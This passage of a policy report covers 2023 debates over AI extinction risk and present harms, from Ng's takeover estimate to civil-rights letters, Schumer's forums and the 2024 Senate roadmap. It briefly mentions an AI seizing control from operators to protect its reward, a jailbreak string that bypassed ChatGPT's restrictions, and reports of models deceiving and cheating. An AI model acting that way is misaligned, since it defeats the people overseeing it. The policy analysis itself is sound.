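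Some senators were not persuaded. The chairman, Mark Warner, said talk of "democratizing access" reminded him of social media companies, which had promised to add guardrails later and had not. Ding agreed that openness helps a technology spread, but doubted that it was the best way to limit harm from the most powerful models. Warner was most worried about AI undermining trust in elections and financial markets. Senator Ron Wyden asked whether Meta would support compulsory testing for bias, and LeCun said he agreed with the principles but did not know the details of Wyden's bill. The senators had come to their concerns independently of LeCun, but these were mostly about the present or near future, which suited his case against the extinction framing.

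In September 2023, French Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne appointed LeCun, along with economists and company founders, to a committee that advised her on generative AI. He also signed open letters that open-source advocates sent to governments.

### Andrew Ng's estimate

Ng began with questions in *Existential Risk?* (Ng, 2023), a letter to readers of his newsletter The Batch the week after the extinction statement. He wrote that he did not understand how AI could cause extinction. He listed bias, job losses and concentration of power as real risks, and cited Emily Bender's view that talk of doom distracted from them. But he respected Hinton and Bengio, and promised to consult people who shared their fears.

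Ng reported back in late October in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. The people he consulted had suggested that terrorists could use AI to make a bioweapon, or that an AI system could inadvertently wipe out humanity. Ng found their arguments "frustratingly vague" and said that they amounted to "it could happen". He wrote that he could not disprove them, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth would not attract murderous aliens. He also argued that the fear was doing harm, because some school students were wary of AI and did not want to contribute to human extinction.

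Ng gave his fullest case in a document for one of Schumer's forums, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023). Unlike most people on either side, he tried to put a number on the risk. He broke an AI takeover into three steps, estimated an upper limit for the chance of each within a century, and multiplied them:

| Step | Ng's upper estimate |
|---|---|
| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | 1 in 1,000 |
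| Other leading systems fail to notice or stop it | 1 in 100 |
| It gains the means to kill everyone, such as nuclear weapons | 1 in 100 |
| All three | 1 in 10 million |

Ng wrote that at that rate, people should expect AI to cause human extinction about once in a billion years. He called the calculation hypothetical and invited others to improve it.

The method is useful because people must say which step they doubt, but its answer is fragile. To multiply the figures, Ng needed the chance of each step given that the earlier ones had happened. A system that had gone wrong despite its developers' precautions would probably be good at hiding it, and rival systems built in similar ways might share its flaw. If each of his three estimates is ten times too low, the risk rises a thousandfold, to 1 in 10,000 per century. He also based the first figure partly on the good behaviour of 2023 models,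 which were far less capable than the systems people feared.

The calculation does not cover misuse, which Ng discussed separately. He said asking a chatbot for a bioweapon was like asking it how to win an Olympic medal, because the advice may be sound but the work remains very hard. Most of the biologists he consulted agreed. He also suggested that fast, cheap cures from well-funded drug companies would be a warning sign, since these should appear before a terrorist with few resources could design a disease.

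Ng wanted governments to regulate applications instead of the underlying technology. He wrote that a large electric motor can do more damage than a small one, but that governments regulate medical devices and weapons rather than motors. He therefore opposed rules that treated a model as risky because its developer had used a lot of computation. He supported fairness rules for lending software, more money for agencies to study the risks, and transparency requirements for platforms with very large audiences.

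Ng was less even-handed about motives. He wrote that companies, charities and individual speakers all gained from spreading fear, but companies backed by AI Fund, the investment firm he ran, gained from optimism about AI and from light regulation of models. The students he described were taking courses from one of those companies.

### The British Computer Society's letter

In Britain, the most widely supported rejection of the extinction warning came from a professional body, the British Computer Society (now BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT). It began collecting signatures for its letter on 7 June 2023, the day Sunak announced the summit, and published it on 18 July with more than 1,370 names, as Fortune (2023) reported. The signatories included the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi and Anne-Marie Imafidon, who runs an organisation that encourages girls to go into science.

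According to BCS's *Sign our open letter on the future of AI*, the three-sentence letter was for "UK Government and Industry". The first sentence says that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" and will be a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". The other two ask Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards, with a code of conduct, international collaboration and "fully resourced regulation", so that "Coded in Britain" becomes a mark of ethical AI.

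The letter gives no reasons for its opening claim, so it is no stronger an argument than the equally brief extinction statement. Its signatures did show ministers that many people in British computing did not share the fear. The condition in its first sentence also makes the disagreement smaller than it looks, since people who signed the extinction statement also thought the outcome depended on decisions not yet made.

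Like Ng, the society wanted rules on the use of AI, not on the technology itself. According to BCS, its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to create and manage AI. A professional body has its own reasons to demand this. Sunak still quoted the extinction statement in a speech in October. He also made a brief concession to doubters, who could be the society's signatories, LeCun or Ng.

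## Civil-rights groups' letters to the White House, June to October 2023

Between June and October 2023, American civil-rights groups wrote to the White House about automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan, and whom the police arrest. They did not address the argument that AI could cause human extinction, which LeCun and Ng disputed. The White House had already published most of what the groups wanted, but no agency or company had to follow it.

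### The AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* appeared in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. It has five principles:

- Safe and effective systems: developers should test a system before use and monitor it afterwards, and should be prepared to withdraw it or never release it.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections: designers and users should check whether a system treats people worse because of race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic, and an independent evaluator should report the results in plain language.
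- Data privacy: a system should collect only the data it strictly needs, and schools, employers and landlords should not watch people continuously where this is likely to limit their rights.
- Notice and explanation: people should know when an automated system is in use and how it contributed to a decision about them.
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can put mistakes right.

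The principles cover any automated system that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services, whether it is a simple formula for scoring tenants or a large language model.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said in a legal notice that the blueprint was not government policy and that its principles did not limit any lawful activity by a government agency, including police, national-security and intelligence work.

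Two announcements gave the groups a chance to change this. In early May, the White House (2023) told reporters that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and management, would issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. On 21 July, the administration announced in a fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, that it was developing an executive order.

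An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch and needs no vote in Congress. Axios noted that Congress had little time left that year to pass a law on AI. A president cannot use an executive order to write a new law for private companies, but can tell agencies what to buy and what conditions to attach to contracts and grants. Biden could therefore make the AI Bill of Rights binding on the government and everyone it paid on his own.

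### The letters

The first letter, *Next Steps to Advance Equity and Civil Rights in Artificial Intelligence*, was dated 13 June, before the order was public knowledge. In it, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and more than 60 other organisations asked the administration to use the OMB guidance to make the AI Bill of Rights binding for every automated system that the government developed, bought, used or funded. They also asked agencies to finish work they had already promised, such as housing guidance on tenant-screening algorithms.

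On 3 August the Center for American Progress (2023), a left-leaning policy institute, wrote to Biden and Harris with eight other groups, including the Leadership Conference, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the NAACP. The nine groups set out their demands for the order in detail:

- The AI Bill of Rights should bind all federal agencies, contractors and grantees in their use of AI. Agencies and contractors should not deploy a system that did not comply, and should stop using any such system already in place.
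- Agencies should submit plans within 90 days of the order and carry them out fully within a year.
- No part of the government should be exempt, including law enforcement and national security. State and local bodies that bought systems with federal grants, including police forces, should comply too.
- A new White House council on AI, or a similar body, should coordinate the work.
- Agencies already had to publish inventories of their AI uses under a 2020 order. These should contain enough information for the public to judge whether each use followed the AI Bill of Rights, in a form that people could understand, and an annual report should assess each agency's progress.
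- Agencies and contractors should practise data minimisation, which means collecting only what they need to provide a product or service, with tighter limits on sensitive data. The administration should also support a federal privacy law.
- Compliance with the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the standards agency NIST, should not count as a substitute. The groups did want agencies to assess every tool under the framework and publish summaries.

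In June, the Leadership Conference and CDT had asked for binding rules through the OMB guidance. Now they said that the guidance alone would not be enough. The most likely reason they asked for more is that the White House had announced an order in the meantime.

The nine groups' demand for no exemptions went well beyond enforcing the blueprint as written, because the blueprint left police and intelligence work largely to other safeguards. The groups argued that biased systems could do severe harm in such work, especially to immigrants and communities of colour, and that state governments and other countries would be watching what the federal government did.

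The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote separately to Harris on the same day. Its *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023) cited at least five known cases in which police had wrongly arrested Black men after a false facial-recognition match. It also cited a finding that 99 per cent of Fortune 500 companies used automated systems in hiring, though this figure does not measure how often the systems discriminated. The ACLU added that the public knew almost nothing about the AI that intelligence agencies and the military were developing to help decide whom to watch and whom to kill.

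The ACLU wanted the principles to apply across the private sector as well. The nine groups' main proposal would not have covered employers without federal contracts or grants, but existing civil-rights laws already covered them. The ACLU therefore asked the White House to direct agencies to investigate discriminatory AI under those laws, tell industries what the laws required of them, and study systems that companies kept hidden.

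Four days later, five research and advocacy groups sent the most technical of the letters, Upturn's *Advancing Anti-Discrimination Testing in an Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). They argued that testing for discrimination was not enough unless finding it had consequences. Researchers had shown that developers can often build several equally accurate models that differ in how they treat groups of people, so the groups wanted agencies to explore ways to make companies search for the least discriminatory one. They also asked for a technology office in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division to test algorithms for bias, much as federal investigators had long tested landlords and lenders undercover.

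The National Urban League (2023), which has 92 local affiliates, wrote to the White House on 8 August to back a binding AI Bill of Rights and data minimisation. It also made two demands about who would share in the benefits of AI: that Black workers be involved and lead at every stage of AI development, and that training and new businesses in Black communities receive support.

On 5 September the Center for American Progress (2023) and its partners wrote again, with more than 60 signatories, including three unions representing teachers, communications workers and service employees. The signatories repeated the demands about scope, deadlines, exemptions and data minimisation, but no longer asked for the council or the fuller inventories. They said they "would not consider it sufficient" for the administration merely to put the AI Bill of Rights into the OMB guidance or to have agencies use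 the NIST framework. Their influence is easier to judge than that of most lobbyists because they wrote down in advance what would fall short.

On 11 October, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Pramila Jayapal and 14 other Democrats in Congress joined the campaign by writing to Biden. They cited the September letter and asked him to incorporate the AI Bill of Rights into his order (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, 2023). They also described how police had wrongly arrested a woman for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, the sixth known wrongful arrest of a Black person caused by a facial-recognition error.

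The lawmakers asked for less than the groups had. They set no deadline, said that "subsequent executive orders" would be enough, and wanted the principles to cover police and national-security work only "wherever possible". They were more specific about procedure. Algorithms that agencies built for their own use would need an independent assessment, as would vendors' products before agencies bought them.

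When Biden signed his AI executive order on 30 October, Rep. Pramila Jayapal and Sen. Ed Markey thanked him for "heeding our call" (*Jayapal, Markey Statement on President Biden’s AI Executive Order*, Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2023). The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights was more reserved in *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step* (2023), and called for more work to make the AI Bill of Rights the basis of federal regulation.

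### Objections from business

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, led the opposition. Jordan Crenshaw, one of its senior vice presidents, told Axios (2023) in August that binding rules would not help American competitiveness and would contradict what the White House had said when it launched the blueprint. The Chamber also said the requirements would be too burdensome, and difficult to enforce without implementation guidance.

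On 17 August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) complained that the administration had written the AI Bill of Rights without consulting widely enough. It had already filed six freedom-of-information requests about the document and now filed more to find out whether officials were using it in federal purchasing.

The nine groups had partly answered the complaint about enforcement by calling for OMB to write detailed instructions for each principle. They also described a year of consultation that included industry, so the two sides disagreed about who had been consulted. The Chamber was right that the blueprint was never meant to be binding, and the groups were writing for that reason.

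The blueprint's wording is a more serious problem, and it partly supports the Chamber's complaint about enforcement. Many of the protections apply only "where appropriate" or "whenever possible". That is reasonable in a statement of principles, but an official enforcing the protections would have to decide what those words mean. Settling their meaning for every agency from the housing department to the CIA within a year would have been very hard.

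### Whom the groups reached

The groups copied their letters to many of the officials who would have to write or carry out an order.

| Date in 2023 | Senders | Addressed to | Officials copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June | The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and more than 60 others | Heads of OMB, the Domestic Policy Council and the science office | 13 |
| 3 August | Center for American Progress and eight others | Biden and Harris | 7 |
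| 3 August | ACLU | Harris | 4 |
| 7 August | Upturn and four others | Biden and Harris | 5 |
| 8 August | National Urban League | Biden and Harris | 7 |
| 5 September | Center for American Progress and more than 50 others | Biden and Harris | 8 |
| 11 October | Office of Sen. Edward Markey, with 15 other lawmakers | Biden | None listed |

Three people received all six of the groups' letters, either directly or as copies: Jeff Zients, the president's chief of staff; Neera Tanden, his domestic policy adviser; and Arati Prabhakar, director of the science office that had published the blueprint. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who later described Biden's alarm at fake images, received five. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, received four; the groups did not want national security exempted. The officials may not have read the letters they were sent.

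Meetings are better evidence of access. On 30 June officials heard union leaders' concerns about jobs, health, privacy and civil rights, according to the White House (2023). On 12 July Harris met ten consumer, labour and civil-rights leaders, five of whom ran organisations that had signed the June letter. Tanden and Prabhakar, who had both received the letter, also attended. According to the White House (2023), the leaders' examples included women denied job interviews by a biased algorithm and warehouse workers who skipped breaks because automated trackers monitored them.

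Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, told reporters after a meeting with Vice President Harris that she had raised AI's threat to public-sector jobs, which had helped many Black workers into the middle class (TheGrio, *VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns*, 2023). She and Maya Wiley, the Leadership Conference's president, took their concerns to senators at Schumer's forums that autumn.

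The visitors got less of a response on policing. CyberScoop's *Civil society, labor and rights groups express concerns about AI* reported that they had raised law enforcement's use of AI and that CDT's president, Alexandra Reeve Givens, said the White House gave no immediate feedback on it. Three weeks later, CDT and its partners asked for an order that did not exempt the police.

Fortune (2023) reported that Biden questioned both technology executives and civil-society advocates at several gatherings in the months before the order. The groups had access, but they were often talking to people who already agreed with them. On 12 July, for example, Harris and Givens both called it a "false choice" to set innovation against protecting people.

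### Extinction in the letters

None of the seven letters mentions extinction. The nine groups urged the administration to focus the order on "current and potential harms", and listed threats to rights, civil liberties, opportunities, jobs, economic well-being and access to services. The list closely follows the blueprint's test of which systems it covers. The ACLU wrote of harms "occurring now", and the lawmakers asked for "near-term safeguards". Defining the order's purpose this way let the senders leave out extinction without arguing against it. The letters do not show whether the senders thought extinction impossible, unlikely or a subject for others to address.

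Givens was more direct when she spoke to Harris. In her remarks, published as *CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable on AI* (Givens, 2023), she warned that attention to generative AI, or to "the long term risks of highly capable models", might distract from the ways AI was already affecting Americans. This was a mild form of the distraction claim, since she described distraction only as a risk and asked Harris to keep working on consumer harms "even as you address other AI issues too".

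The nine groups could be mild because their main demand did not conflict with what people worried about extinction wanted. They mostly asked for rules on AI that the government used or paid for. Those rules would not have applied to a company that trained a very powerful model without federal money, the kind of company the pause letter's organisers wanted to restrain. Biden could therefore put both sets of rules into one order, although many of the same officials would then have to carry them out.

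## Senator Schumer's AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who led the US Senate majority, held nine private meetings called AI Insight Forums between 13 September and 6 December 2023. Senators heard both the extinction warning and objections to it there. The guests included company heads who had signed the extinction statement, civil-rights leaders who were writing to the White House at the time, and investors who warned against strict rules.

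### Private meetings in place of hearings

Schumer announced the forums in June, saying that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not sufficient for AI, according to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), published by the news site Tech Policy Press. At a hearing, senators from one committee question a few witnesses in public. At each forum, 15 to 22 guests talked to one another for a few hours while senators moderated and reporters waited outside. Schumer's co-hosts were Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

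The four hosts, who made up the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, also issued the invitations. They later explained that AI did not fit under any single committee, and that they wanted developers, users, suppliers, academics, unions and civil-rights leaders to challenge one another candidly. Guests spoke more freely than they would have at a hearing, but the public could learn what happened only from written statements and whatever the guests chose to tell reporters.

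Complaints began before the first forum, when Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *Fortune*, in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*, that the government was limiting who could join the conversation. More than 65 senators attended the first forum, but the rules barred them from asking questions. One of them, Elizabeth Warren, said that closed sessions for "tech giants" set a "terrible precedent" for making laws.

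In October more than 85 digital-rights groups asked lawmakers to work closely with civil society. Access Now, one of the signatories, counted only three civil-society organisations at the second forum a week later. This strict count excluded guests such as Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped to write the AI Bill of Rights and had since returned to academic posts.

### Who attended

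Miller's tracker gives the best available record of attendance, though it does not break down every forum by sector.

| Forum in 2023 | Guests | From industry | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 13 September | 22 | About 60 per cent, from well-known technology companies | Union leaders, civil-rights advocates, researchers |
| Third, on work, 1 November | 15 | 4 | 5 union leaders, 3 academics, 3 people from think tanks |
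| Fourth, on high-impact uses, 1 November | 16 | 7 | 3 academics, 2 people from civil society, 2 consultants, 2 unclassified |
| First six together | 108 | 44 | Nearly 40 people from civil society, 14 academics |
| Ninth, on national security, 6 December | 21 | The largest group, from technology and defence | 2 civil-liberties groups, 1 union |

Representation improved after the first forum, where about 13 of the 22 guests came from technology companies. Industry supplied only a little over a third of the guests at the next five forums. The improvement did not last to the ninth forum, where Patrick Toomey of the ACLU was one of very few people to argue that national-security agencies needed enforceable limits on their use of AI. Most of the technology companies there asked for more government money.

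Miller included unions and think tanks in the civil-society column, and the think tanks ranged from the Center for American Progress to the conservative Heritage Foundation. Some of these guests wanted binding civil-rights rules, while others wanted hardly any new rules.

Senators also lost interest. Apart from the four hosts, Miller listed only two who attended any part of the eighth forum, which covered catastrophic risk, although congressional staff filled the room.

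### Chief executives and advocates at the first forum

The guests on 13 September included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Sam Altman and Sundar Pichai of Google. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference also attended. According to Haddad (2023), in *Maya Wiley, President and CEO of the Leadership Conference*, she spoke two days later about being one of only four advocates among the executives. The number depends on who counts as an advocate, since the guests also included three union presidents and Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher and Mozilla fellow who studies how to audit AI systems.

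Wiley complained that Musk had taken "the headlines and sound bites" by predicting the end of civilisation while ignoring the ways AI was already affecting people. This version of the distraction claim fits the press coverage better than the meeting itself. Miller could establish that the meeting covered elections and deepfakes, high-risk uses, jobs, national security, and privacy, including facial recognition.

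Schumer asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand. Doing so committed them to little. Some wanted a new agency, others preferred to rely on existing bodies such as NIST, and no company offered new commitments. In a union statement after the forum, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, asked for "both innovation and commonsense safeguards", as almost anyone in the room could have done.

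### Bias and facial recognition at the fourth forum

The fourth forum, held on 1 November, the day Harris spoke in London, was much closer to the present-harms agenda. It covered hiring, housing, lending, health care and policing.

Arvind Narayanan, one of the first critics of the pause letter, argued that some AI products, such as software marketed for assessing job candidates from video, do not work for anyone. This problem is separate from discrimination, because a hiring tool could treat every group alike and still be useless. He wanted companies to disclose how well their products performed, and suggested that the government consider minimum standards for products used in especially consequential decisions.

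Margaret Mitchell would have liked more time on data and consent. She told Miller that she hoped for rules to protect individuals, because corporations "are good at protecting themselves". Cathy O'Neil, who runs the algorithm-auditing firm ORCAA, also took part, and participants discussed auditing, among other subjects.

The most controversial guest was Hoan Ton-That, head of the facial-recognition company Clearview AI. He described how Ukraine had used its software to identify Russian soldiers and how it had helped investigators find child abusers. A labour leader replied that people had also used facial recognition to watch workers and unmask protesters. Several guests told Miller that Ton-That spoke for a notable share of the time. Dominique Harrison, who works on racial equity, wanted to say more about unfair lending after bankers had praised AI's benefits, but the two hours ran out.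 The number of guests from each sector is therefore a poor guide to whose arguments the senators heard.

In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (Schumer, 2023), Schumer said that unchecked bias could cause "very real harms", especially to marginalised communities, and that the federal government "must be involved in creating guardrails" against it.

### The probability of doom

The eighth forum, on 6 December, was about "doomsday scenarios". In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) reminded the guests of the pause letter and said the goal was "not to cause panic". The letter had evidently helped put the subject on the Senate's agenda, or at least given Schumer a convenient way to introduce it.

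He then gave each of the 17 guests 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)". These were the probabilities they put on a catastrophe and on a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make such systems safe, gave a figure in double digits. He told Miller that the exact number hardly mattered, because the odds of a coin flip and of Russian roulette would both be unacceptable.

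Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a policy institute, compared the risk with other unproven ones, such as physicists creating a black hole in a particle accelerator. Stuart Russell rejected the question, saying that doom was "a decision problem" because people would decide what happened. His objection is a good one, since a forecast is of limited use to Congress if it leaves out what lawmakers might do.

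Russell was more struck by who had answered zero. He told Miller that these guests coincided "almost perfectly" with those with a financial interest in the matter, and that he was a little surprised the senators had invited them. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Andrew Ng, two of the most outspoken sceptics, both invested in AI companies. After campaigning against a Californian bill on catastrophic risks, Casado told Fortune (2024) that as a venture capitalist "clearly I've got a bias".

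But money does not explain every view at the forums. OpenAI and Anthropic sent people too, and the heads of both companies had signed the extinction statement. Ng suspected that people who spread fear of AI profited from doing so.

### What the guests put in writing

Fifteen guests submitted statements, according to the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. They included Ng, Casado, the scientists who feared a catastrophe, and Renée Cummings, a data scientist at the University of Virginia.

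Bourgon (2023) was the most pessimistic of those scientists. In *Written statement*, he thought the AI systems of 2023 posed no existential threat, but he called human extinction "the most likely outcome" if developers built AI smarter than people before anyone solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match people's.

Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, called catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one", and described three ways in which an AI system might come to have dangerous goals:

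- A person could deliberately tell it to put its own survival first.
- Its developers could try to build in safety constraints and fail, as when researchers found a string of characters that made ChatGPT ignore its restrictions.
- A system trained by rewards could come to value the reward itself, and take control from its operators in order to keep supplying it.

He conceded that nobody could be very confident about dangers that researchers had not yet reproduced in a laboratory.

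*Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) covers bias, manipulation, disinformation and jobs before extinction. Russell and Bengio both wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe, as drug companies must for new medicines. Bengio wanted this proof before a company finished training a dangerous system, and he also wanted an off-switch that a regulator could trigger. Russell wanted the government to remove any system that copied itself, broke into other computers or revealed secrets useful to an enemy. He proposed that every copy of an open model register itself and contain code that let the regulator shut it down. He did not explain how to stop users, who can modify open models, from deleting that code.

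Bourgon asked for licences for frontier AI, a register of advanced chips, and an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe.

Janet Haven, director of the research institute Data & Society, argued in *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023) that hypothetical threats from AI were "unprovable and unfalsifiable", whereas politicians who tried to prevent nuclear war had known what the bombs did to people. She asked Congress to start instead by requiring testing, transparency and the option of not using a system at all. These rules would help people wrongly denied medical benefits or arrested because of software, and would also help officials notice new dangers. Testing had already shown researchers, for example, that AI could help design poisons.

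This is a better argument than simply calling the warnings a distraction, because it offers something to people who fear extinction. But a test before release may come too late if a system becomes dangerous during training, which is why Bengio wanted a check at that stage. The evidence has also changed since Haven wrote. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* reported in 2026 that some frontier models had shown early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of their own situation. These signs make parts of the argument testable, though they fall well short of showing that AI will cause extinction.

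Haven also pointed out that a system perfectly aligned with its developer's wishes can still do harm if the developer wants the wrong thing, which better engineering cannot fix. Bengio largely agreed, and warned that even controllable AI could give a few people too much economic, political or military power.

Ng and Casado also made the distraction claim. Ng wrote that leaders in Congress and the White House had "limited bandwidth", and that sensational fears might keep them from dealing with products that were actually risky. Casado (2023) said in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* that "doomerism" could divert attention from cybersecurity and consumer data. Haven and Casado disagreed about regulation, though. Haven wanted Congress to give principles like those in the AI Bill of Rights the force of law, while Casado warned that "overbearing regulations" would give the lead to China.

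Casado's case for open models depended partly on a claim that other guests contradicted. He wrote, without citing any research, that the AI industry had "now solved" the problem of explaining how models reach their conclusions. Russell wrote that the inner workings of these models were largely impossible to understand, and Bourgon wrote that nobody really understood them.

### Regulatory capture, and Schumer's conclusions

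Casado and Ng both made the regulatory-capture argument in writing. According to Omaar, the guests also discussed whether alarm about AI came from real fear or from an interest in regulatory capture. Others told Miller that attendees quickly dismissed the capture argument, but their reasons for doing so are not on record. The dismissal is weak evidence against the argument, since the attendees included people from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as scientists whose own proposals were under attack.

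Open models had received a friendlier response at the sixth forum, on privacy and liability. The Mozilla Foundation had just published a joint statement defending openness, and its president, Mark Surman, was surprised that the guests did not treat such models as simply a security threat.

Schumer (2023) closed the eighth forum by calling for guardrails against both short-term risks, such as bias, and long-term ones (*Senator Schumer Closing Statement*). He said that open source could help with safety, and that alignment research was "key to decreasing existential risk". Young told the Washington Examiner, in *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, that there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and that the Senate needed a way to measure them.

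### The roadmap of May 2024

Schumer said in November that legislation was months away. After the last forums, Rounds mentioned "five or six" bills but would not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). By April, a Senate staffer told Axios (2024) that committees understood the issues and were waiting for the go-ahead.

On 15 May 2024 the four senators published a 31-page policy roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, rather than a bill. In the first chapter they urged Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence. They made no comparably firm proposal for regulation, and most of their other recommendations were for committees to "consider", "explore" or "develop" something.

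The senators' position on bias was much weaker than Schumer had promised in his closing remarks in November. They wrote that existing civil-rights laws must apply to AI, and that committees might add requirements for high-risk uses "if necessary". But they only acknowledged that "some have concerns" about unequal effects, including unintended bias. They were firmer on privacy and supported a federal law that would include data minimisation, as civil-rights groups had asked the White House to do in 2023.

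The senators also did little with the extinction warning. They mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" once, in the introduction. In the chapter on national security, they asked committees to define AGI, estimate its likelihood and assess how much harm it could do. They did not adopt Bengio's burden of proof or off-switch, or Bourgon's licences.

People worried about catastrophe had more influence on the type of regulation that the senators preferred. Some proposals from the forums would have regulated models by the computing power used to train them, and others would have regulated AI by its use. The senators favoured rules based on what a model can do, with indirect measures of capability where tests were inadequate. They also asked for a framework to decide when developers must test models before release. This was closer to Bengio's approach than to that of Ng, who wanted to regulate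 applications.

The roadmap put innovation and competition with China ahead of both extinction risk and present harms. It gave more pages to present harms, but catastrophic risk had more influence on its plan for supervising models. Neither concern led to a legal duty on companies.

### The replies, and what Congress did next

Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected reactions to the roadmap in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. IBM's chief executive praised it. Nelson said that compromise had stripped it of protections for fundamental rights, and the law professor Spencer Overton pointed out that the word "bias" appeared only three times, twice in the appendix. Wiley called the roadmap "a first small step" and welcomed the passage on privacy, but told Roll Call (2024) that it was "scant on details". The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter,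 warned that companies were still racing to build riskier systems "without meaningful guardrails or oversight".

Five days later, civil-society groups published their own report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Friends of the Earth, 2024). The privacy organisation EPIC (2024) said that it and 52 other organisations and advocates, including Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, were behind the report. The groups and advocates declined to analyse the roadmap in depth because they thought industry had dominated the process. Instead, they set out 11 areas for enforceable law, with links to 206 sources. The areas included racial justice, immigration, labour, privacy, competition and climate change, but not extinction.

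The groups' evidence of industry influence is mixed. They wrote that 41 per cent of forum participants had ties to the technology industry, a large share but not a majority, which matches Miller's count after only six forums. They also reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had spent about $64 million on federal lobbying in a year. This shows how much access the companies could afford, but not which sentences of the roadmap they changed. The groups also overstated what the senators had left out. They said the process had ignored the environment, but the roadmap includes a request for data on the energy use of data centres, though partly for the sake of competitiveness.

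AI Now, one of the contributors, called the forums a "stalling tactic". Nobody has shown that Schumer intended to stall, but the forums and the wait for the roadmap took about eight months in which committees could have been working on bills. The roadmap then referred the questions back to those committees.

One of its narrower proposals, legislation on intimate images shared without consent, did become law when Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. It addresses a present harm, but not the discrimination that civil-rights groups had put first.

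Broad safety rules took longer. Senator Bernie Sanders later arranged another private briefing on the dangers of AI and invited researchers instead of executives, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. That week, OpenAI was still asking Congress for mandatory national rules based on requirements it said it already met. Casado had warned the eighth forum that established companies would exploit such rules.

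## The union and civil-society letter to Rishi Sunak

On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including unions and civil-society groups, sent Sunak an open letter. They complained that his government had largely excluded such groups from the AI safety summit he was to host at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. American union and civil-rights leaders, by contrast, had met Harris and the senators.

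Three groups coordinated the letter. The Trades Union Congress (TUC) is a federation of 48 British unions with about 5.5 million members. Connected by Data campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, and Open Rights Group campaigns for privacy and free expression online.

### What the signatories told Sunak

*AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, by Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, quoted most of the letter. The signatories complained that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" and the government had involved civil society in a "selective and limited" way. They said the companies that built the most advanced systems were meanwhile trying to shape the rules for those systems.

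The signatories also objected to the agenda, which they called "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. They pointed instead to employers using algorithms to fire people, and to lenders who could profile applicants unfairly by identity or postcode. They said people were living with biometric surveillance and discredited software for predicting crime, while a few large companies squeezed out artists and small businesses.

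The signatories did not dispute that extinction was possible, and wrote that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

Their only request was that the people most exposed to harm from AI should have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", at the summit and in the work that followed. They named no law, regulator or deadline. This probably made it easier to recruit signatories, since a teachers' union and a software foundation can agree on who should attend a meeting without agreeing on what a law should require. But it left no clear standard for judging whether the campaign had succeeded. The signatories of the American groups' letter of 5 September, by contrast, had said in advance what would fall short.

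### Timing, signatories and press coverage

The letter came out two days before the summit, too late to change the agenda or most of the invitations. The UK government had already published the summit's scope on 25 September, but the coordinators could still hope to influence press coverage and what the government did next. They gave the story to the Financial Times first. The next day, all three groups spoke at a forum on AI and society in London, where Connected by Data ran a workshop on an alternative agenda for Bletchley.

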